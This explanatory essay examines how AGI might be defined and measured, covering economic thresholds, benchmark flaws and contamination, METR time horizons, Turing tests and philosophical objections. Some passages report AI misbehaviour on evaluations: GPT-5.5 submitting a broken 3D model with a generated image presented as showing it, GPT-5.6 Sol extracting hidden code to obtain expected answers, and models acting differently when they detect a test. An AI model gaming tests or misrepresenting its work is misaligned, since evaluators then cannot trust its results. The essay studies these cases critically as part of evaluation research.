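Checking AI work takes skill too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to save money and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, along with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but had been made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the problem.

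### The delay between ability and economic effect

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure what a system can do, whether or not anyone employs it. The Charter and Nilsson's test both allow AGI to be judged this way. Others want a threshold based on actual effects on employment, output or profit. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly once agreed on $100 billion in profit. Such a threshold will be met only after AGI has arrived, and perhaps long after.

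Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and GDP growth "lagging indicators" because new technologies can be slow to spread. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Anthropic notes in its labour market research that AI could in theory speed up the authorisation of repeat prescriptions, but that it had not observed anyone using its Claude models for this. It lists possible reasons for such gaps, including legal constraints, software requirements, the need for a human to verify the work and the limitations of the models.

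Reorganising work also takes time. Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Travel websites, for instance, did not imitate a travel agent on the telephone. He concludes that measuring AI against human abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be. This weakens GDPval as a forecast of economic change, but not as a measure of ability.

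A large gain in one task can become a small gain in output. Suppose a software release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and the other work is unchanged, coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77. The team can then produce 30% more releases in the same time.

Some of the 64 hours may be spent on approvals that will disappear once companies trust the tools. But a system that could outperform people at most of the work would presumably also help with testing and planning. A modest rise in releases could therefore reflect an economy that is slow to adapt or a system that falls short of the Charter's standard, and economic statistics alone cannot distinguish between the two.

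AI can affect the economy before it can do most paid work to a professional standard. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.3 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to language models had fallen by about 7%, at a time when the best AI completed about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. The two figures cover different work, but demand could plausibly fall first, because a client who would once have paid $100 for a poster may settle for a worse one that costs almost nothing.

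It is also hard to separate the effects of AI from other causes when the whole market is falling. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the market as a whole fell by 19.1%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. People could use these figures to support almost any view about AGI.

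### Why wait for economic evidence?

The best argument for an economic threshold is that it measures what most people care about. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, amistrongeryet asks whether an AI can "hold down a job". For a worker who loses a job to a machine, it matters little that the machine has a poor working memory. Survey questions about when machines will automate all labour reflect the same concern.

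Economic evidence is also harder to fake than benchmark scores. A developer can train a model on puzzles that resemble a benchmark, and 220 of GDPval's tasks are public. The developer would find it much harder to get thousands of firms to keep paying for years for work that does not meet their needs. Revenue can still mislead for a while if a company sells below cost or customers buy out of curiosity, so renewed contracts and profits are better evidence than first sales.

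How much the delay matters depends on the purpose. An economic historian can wait ten years for good data, but a government that wants to prepare for mass unemployment would do better to use GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, despite their gaps. It could also run a trial that placed an AI in a few hundred ordinary jobs for six months, with real clients, colleagues and vague instructions. The result would depend on which jobs were chosen, but the trial would cover much of what both benchmarks leave out and would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

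## What a test result can and cannot establish

If a model solves a kind of problem that is new to it without help, it can solve problems of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, a confusing prompt or a faulty tool. Success in a fair test is therefore stronger evidence than failure, and a score is often a lower bound on what the model can do.

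In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the same network, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### What larger budgets reveal

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much these limits matter. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets on five benchmarks, without retraining them. When a model's context filled up, they compacted it. The models could also submit up to 999 answers in each run, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

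| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

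The FrontierMath figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro are small partly because testers already allow large token budgets there. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, but letting models revise their answers raised their success rate by 14 points. A tester who varied only the token budget would have concluded too early that the models had reached their limit.

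These scores are generous in one respect, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In practice, a user has to settle on one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting a model's score against its token budget. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the score has levelled off, a failure is better evidence of a real limit, at least under that test setup. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so testing with a fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is.

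A better harness can also raise a score without retraining, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but it may then be unclear whose ability the score reflects. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones on tasks that involve inferring what other people believe and whether someone is deceiving them. The strong model worked out the task's structure once and wrote it into the harness, which brought the weaker model's performance closer to that of much stronger models, though some failures remained. The combined system is better at those tasks, but if it needs a stronger model to write a new harness for every new kind of task, its success is poor evidence that the weaker model is general.

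Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which can bias a score in either direction.

### Contaminated and faulty tests

A success is only convincing if the test is fair, and two of the best-known benchmarks in AI turned out to have serious faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model gets the code and a description of what is wrong with it, and must write a fix that passes hidden checks.

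OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden checks rejected correct fixes. One required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description never mentions that name. Others tested for features missing from the description.

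About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the questions or answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the checks required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of the official fixes. Those 31 problems are worth about six points, the same amount the best score had risen in the previous six months.

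Faulty checks made models look less capable than they were, while contamination made them look more capable, and the total score does not show which effect was larger.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had checks so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the checks required. The broken tasks may also help explain why larger budgets hardly raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, since a larger budget doesn't help with a task that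 has no fair solution.

Errors in FrontierMath mostly made its scores understate models' ability. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, once estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, based on a second review of a random sample. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released the corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

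Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer can easily miss a mistake. Checking an answer to such a problem is not clearly easier than finding one, contrary to the usual assumption. As models approach or pass the level of the people who write the tests, designers may increasingly need to use AI to find errors, as Epoch did.

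FrontierMath also has a possible source of contamination. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that OpenAI trained its models on those solutions, though having access to them is not evidence that it did. For an OpenAI model, results on the 50 questions whose solutions were withheld are therefore better evidence.

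### Construct validity

Even a test with a correct answer key and no contamination may not measure what its designers claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test, for instance, has low construct validity if a model can pass it by recalling facts.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth of the benchmark articles never defined the ability they meant to measure, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Only 53% of all the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

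One example is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The competition is still a good test for the students who enter it.

The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately well. The articles also date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not include GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or ARC-AGI-3. But the review still shows a problem with trying to show generality by adding up many benchmarks. About four-fifths of the benchmarks it covered relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer has to be identical to the official one. A system could pass a hundred tests of this kind and still be poor at work that has no single right answer.

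### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, which METR mostly estimates by paying professionals to do the tasks and averaging their successful attempts. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that can take this form:

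P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (d ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here d is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, meaning the value of d at which the chance of success is 50%, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person, so the horizon does not show that it can work alone for two hours. The success rate is also an average, and the chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

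Half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR therefore also gives an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

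Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. If a definition of AGI required an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability, Opus 4.6 would meet that requirement and GPT-5.2 would not. At 80% reliability, both would fall far short. Extrapolating the curve to 99% reliability gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

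The measure also has an upper limit. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has had the same difficulty with its cybersecurity exercises, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. In May 2026 it reported that two new models succeeded nearly every time on the longest exercises. It has since estimated that the best models, given larger budgets, have an 80% horizon of about 14 hours, longer than any of the exercises.

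A test result can also depend on how testers score cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June 2026. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. If the pass mark were a 40-hour working week, Sol would fail under the first method and pass under the other two.

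None of the three treatments is clearly right. Cheating shows that a model can find a loophole, which is a different ability from doing the task. But counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the margin of error ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

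METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would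 turn 12 hours into anything from 5 to 28. METR (2026) changed its own estimate for GPT-5 by 55% in January, when it revised its tasks and testing software. This is a problem for capability thresholds, because whether a model passes depends on its horizon rather than on the trend.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

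Longer tasks would extend the scale, and METR has begun to add them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities involved in AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

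Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, and so greatly overstate the length of real research work that AI can do. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that work there is messier and the time horizons much shorter. METR accepts part of this, since it has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. A time horizon can therefore understate what a model could do on METR's tasks with a larger budget, and still overstate what it can do in ordinary work.

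### From a score to a probability

Bayes' theorem shows how far a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that a system is AGI, that 95% of AGI systems would pass, and that 20% of other systems would pass too, perhaps because of contamination. These figures are invented, but they make the reasoning easy to follow. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are AGI:

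| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AGI systems | 95 | 5 |
| 900 other systems | 180 | 720 |

Suppose 1,000 systems take a test and 100 of them are AGI. Of the 275 that pass, 95 are AGI, so a pass raises the probability that a system is AGI from 10% to about 35%. A system that passes is therefore still probably not AGI. Of the 725 that fail, only 5 are AGI, so a failure lowers the probability to about 0.7%.

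Now suppose that only 60% of AGI systems pass because of weak elicitation. Forty of them then fail along with the 720 others, so a system that fails still has about a 5% probability of being AGI. This is more than seven times the earlier figure and may justify some precautions, but it is far too low to declare AGI.

Testers who want a pass to be convincing should therefore focus on reducing false positives. If every AGI system passed instead of 95%, a pass would raise the probability that a system is AGI only to 36%. If the share of other systems that pass fell from 20% to 5%, a pass would raise it to 68%. Better elicitation matters most for making a failure convincing.

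A second test helps if it is independent of the first. With the original figures, passing two such tests would raise the probability to about 71%. But if both tests use questions from the same public websites, a model that saw those questions in training may pass both, and the second pass adds little evidence.

The starting probability matters as well. Someone who initially gave a system a 1% chance of being AGI should raise that to about 5% after it passes the test once, while someone who started at 50% should go to 83%. So two people can agree on everything about a test and still disagree about whether the system that passed it is AGI.

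The 95%, the share of AGI systems that would pass, is the hardest rate to estimate. Doctors can try a new test on patients they already know have the disease, but there is no system that everyone accepts as AGI. Testers can at least estimate the false positive rate by training a system that is clearly not AGI to do well on the test and seeing whether it passes. People are the nearest substitute for AGI systems, but they do not always do well, as the human testers' results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

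## Whether any threshold can define AGI

A threshold can define what something is, provide evidence of it, or set a convention. Having 79 protons is what makes an atom gold. A yellow colour is evidence of gold but not proof, since pyrite is also yellow. Bullion traders accept a bar as gold if it is at least 99.5% pure, a convention they could change without altering any metal.

If a capability threshold defines AGI, every system that reaches it is AGI. If the threshold is only evidence of AGI, a system could reach it and still not be AGI. If it is a convention for using the term, it can be inconvenient but not false.

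### Tests that machines have passed

Playing chess well once looked like proof of general intelligence. In 1958, Allen Newell and colleagues placed chess at the core of human intellectual endeavour. In a passage MIRI quotes, they cautioned that there might be a trick that worked extremely well but was as different from human chess as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw no such trick at the time. Searching through huge numbers of positions turned out to be one. As IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out, a program could be a chess champion and lack the general intelligence to play even checkers. Google's detailed road maps were a similar trick for self-driving cars.

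Alan Turing's test was a more serious candidate, because a conversation can turn to almost any subject. In his 1950 proposal, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Language models came close in 2023. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games in an online version, while people did so in 66%.

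Two years later, Jones and Bergen ran the full three-way version with 126 students and 158 paid online participants (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Each interrogator had five minutes to message a person and an AI on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. The results come from 1,023 games.

| System | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
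|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so interrogators were more likely to pick GPT-4.5 with a persona than the real person. The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The model had to use some slang, leave off full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world.

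In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some mistook ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and is "not a direct test of intelligence".

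They also argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This argument is less convincing, because the same model won twice as often when it was told to write like a teenager and hide its knowledge, and those instructions could hardly have doubled its intelligence.

### Moved goalposts or bad tests

Critics who say a test was the wrong one after a machine passes it can seem unwilling to accept the result. The title of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* expresses this complaint. The critics would reply that the machine's success showed them what was wrong with the test.

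One way to choose between these readings is to check whether the objection was raised before machines succeeded or made up afterwards. Newell and colleagues described the possible flaw in chess before any machine played it well. Critics of Turing's test were already warning in 1964 that people are poor judges of intelligence because they see minds in simple systems, so neither objection was made up afterwards.

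Another check is whether ordinary people would meet the new requirement. It is fair to require a machine to remember yesterday's conversation, because most people can. Demanding a revolutionary scientific discovery is moving the goalposts, at least if the standard is human-level ability, since few people have made one. Ben Goertzel's complaint to Musser that OpenAI's Astra lacks a creative spark falls between these cases, because its fairness depends on how many people have such a spark.

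Definitions can also be changed to make AGI easier to reach. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. Revising a definition is not always suspicious. MIRI's 2013 article said openly that its author expected to choose a new working definition within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

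The record of failed tests is good evidence that no single skill defines AGI. If AGI meant playing chess at grandmaster level, Deep Blue would have been AGI, and hardly anyone thinks it was. The record is weaker evidence against broad thresholds such as DeepMind's levels, because no system has yet reached a demanding one and then turned out to be narrow.

### Why there is no last step

Broad thresholds have a different problem. A pocket calculator is not AGI, and if a system is not AGI, gaining the ability to do one more task out of a million does not seem to make it AGI. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that no system could be AGI, even one that did everything people can do.

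Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning would show that adding grains of sand one at a time never makes a heap. It would also show that no child ever becomes an adult. These conclusions are false, so the reasoning must be flawed, and it cannot prove that AGI is impossible or that the term is meaningless.

Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. Timothy Williamson holds that one of the steps is false, so a single grain makes the difference, but nobody can know which. Kit Fine considers every reasonable way of making the word precise. A system is AGI if it counts as AGI on all of them, and it is not if it counts on none. If it counts on only some, there is no definite answer. On Fine's view, a pass mark of 70% is one reasonable choice among many, and nobody could discover that the true boundary was 71%.

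Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones applied something like Fine's procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on capability levels, psychological testing or efficient learning. Under definitions based on economic work, the claim could not be settled without evidence that the systems could replace workers. By Fine's standard, the systems were borderline cases of AGI.

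The definitions of AGI measure different things, so a system can improve greatly on one and not at all on another. The disputed systems were therefore borderline in a somewhat different way from a small pile of sand, which always gets closer to being a heap with more sand. A system strong enough to satisfy every reasonable definition would still end the dispute.

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared approaching AGI to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is real, but it becomes harder to tell whether the car has arrived as it gets closer. Passengers leaving Chicago all know that they are not there yet and which way to go. On the outskirts they may disagree about whether a particular commuter town counts as part of the Bay Area, but they all agree that they have arrived once they reach San Francisco.

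The comparison is a good answer to the argument that AGI cannot be reached because its boundary is vague. It also suggests that arguments about whether AGI has arrived should become more common as it gets closer. They have become more common, but this is weak evidence that AGI is near, because companies that profit from claiming AGI would provoke such arguments even if it were far off.

The comparison with driving to San Francisco works less well if an AI system's abilities are uneven. The car will eventually reach a place that everybody accepts is San Francisco, but an AI system might become superhuman at most things while remaining unable to do a few that people find easy. People could then disagree for a long time about whether it is AGI.

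### Disagreement about values

In 2023 a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. Aguilera Briones recounts that critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence, a dispute that more test results would not have settled.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1955) describes concepts whose proper use involves endless disputes about what that use is. Democracy and art are standard examples. Two people can know the same facts about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because calling it a democracy also praises it. They can give each other reasons, but no fact settles the disagreement.

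Aguilera Briones finds that the term AGI expresses approval, combines many abilities and is open to revision, and that rival groups use it while knowing that others dispute it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls AGI a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. Choosing the tasks for an AGI test means deciding which abilities matter, and people with different values will choose differently.

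There are reasons for caution in relying on Gallie. Pennanen (2021) concludes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a study of Gallie's thesis and its influence, that attempts to show that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Gallie also required the disputing parties to recognise a shared original example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

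A recognised authority can settle some disputes about classification. Astronomers argued about whether Pluto was a planet until the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition in 2006, and textbooks adopted it even though many people disliked the result. AGI has no body with that authority, and more money depends on the answer. So Gallie's prediction that evidence alone will not end the dispute seems right for now, even if his theory is wrong because people are using one word for several different measurements.

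### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models had already achieved generality. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow, unreliable and hard to use. People now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed to do almost any calculation, and later machines were better but no more general.

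Agüera y Arcas still holds this view and tells Musser that AGI arrived when models started to have language. He thinks language is special because predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that can do it well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

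Separating generality from skill makes the claim that AGI has arrived easier to defend but less important. If a system can be general while doing most things badly, an employer or a government learns very little from the arrival of AGI. Most capability thresholds include a level of skill for this reason.

In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks used a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and required real skill as well as breadth. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but think that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

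They then weigh evidence at three levels of difficulty, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what Turing's test requires. The middle includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say current models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third. Chen concludes that if individual humans have general intelligence, these models do too.

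Whether AI met this standard depends largely on whether "a human" means one person or people in general. In the month the article appeared, the best AI completed about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That falls far short of almost all tasks if the standard covers everything that some human can do. The result matters less if the comparison is with one person, because hardly anybody can both animate a pair of earbuds and arrange a song. But most people could learn a good part of either job, so comparing AI with one person raises the question of learning again.

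The *Nature* article replies that slow learning does not matter, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but the argument assumes that intelligence is the skill a system ends up with, which François Chollet denies. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet.

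Their treatment of the body has a similar weakness. They call requiring a body a human-centred bias, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found this puzzling because their own definition is human-centred. If AGI means doing what humans can do, they need a reason to leave out tasks that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises another slip, from general intelligence to AGI, and suggests that the question itself may be the real problem.

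The *Nature* article is right that nobody should demand more of machines than of people, and its examples show that current systems have considerable general ability. These systems meet one reasonable standard for AGI, but the article does not show that people who use a different standard are mistaken.

### Whether behaviour can show intelligence

Days after the *Nature* article appeared, the philosopher Edward Feser attacked its whole method in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He says the article's definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition based on performance cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal cannot distinguish it from pyrite.

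Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language follows from this capacity but is not the same thing. He compares AI to stage magic, which can never become real magic however good the illusions get. He argues that AI programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better results only make the imitation more convincing.

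A complete threshold definition avoids the circularity by listing its tasks. The argument about meaning is harder to answer, but Feser needs to explain why it does not apply to people too, since brain cells also respond only to physical and chemical signals. One reader of his post asked how children learn what words mean if they have only physical interactions to learn from.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, raised a similar objection with fewer assumptions. He imagined a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. A machine that only looked up replies in this table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Defenders of behavioural tests often answer that the table would be too large to build. Messages in Jones and Bergen's experiment could have up to 300 characters. With 30 symbols, that allows about 10⁴⁴³ different full-length messages,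 while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant, and he is right if a threshold is meant to define intelligence, because one possible machine that passes without intelligence refutes the definition. But size matters a great deal if passing is meant to be evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build the table, so a real system that answers new questions well must be working some other way.

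Maudlin compares judging intelligence with judging fruit. A glance is normally enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, testers should consider how a system was built and trained. Even people who reject Feser's conclusion have reason to do this, since a right answer is much weaker evidence of intelligence if the model saw it in training.

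*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not cover all of them. This version of the worry is more testable, since somebody could build the missing tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system AGI would have to copy. If so, machines should keep failing at something, which becomes harder to believe with each new success.

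*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) takes the opposite side, suggesting that human intelligence may consist mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. If it does, a system made of millions of specialised modules should count as general too. MIRI's hypothetical "Kludge AI" is a small version of such a system, and MIRI conceded that individual people, like Kludge AI, are poor or mediocre at most tasks. It is unclear whether such a system could transfer its learning between fields, but testers can check this by giving it new tasks.

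Feser's argument is about whether a machine understands anything, so it does not affect a definition that concerns only what a system can do. A machine that could do every job would have huge consequences whether or not it understood what it was doing. Feser could accept that such a machine met OpenAI's Charter definition and still deny that it was intelligent.

### Whether reaching AGI would matter

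In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that the moment of reaching AGI has no special importance under any definition. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property, since no particular level of capability stands out and new technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

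Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions of AGI into those based on a system's effects, its inner workings and its behaviour in tests. Effects depend as much on laws and employers as on the system, so nobody can measure them in a laboratory. Inner workings are hard to observe. Behaviour in tests is measurable, but developers can improve the scores without making the system more useful. They conclude that people care about AGI because of its effects but have to define it by its properties, and that the link between the two is weak. People can therefore identify AGI by its effects only in retrospect.

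AGI could be momentous without being obvious when somebody first builds it, which is one answer to people who ask why anyone would fail to notice it. Fermi split uranium atoms without recognising that he had done so, even though fission later made the atomic bomb possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A very capable system without access to money, machines or the internet can do little harm. This is a strong reason not to infer danger directly from a test score. It is a weaker reason for reassurance, because people would have to keep restricting systems that would be more profitable with fewer restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that businesses will have good reasons to keep oversight and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

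Their own essay allows that one threshold might matter, the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves without limit. They think this is possible and want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this threshold, since a system could be AGI and be far from improving itself, or the reverse. This supports replacing the label with more specific thresholds rather than ignoring thresholds altogether.

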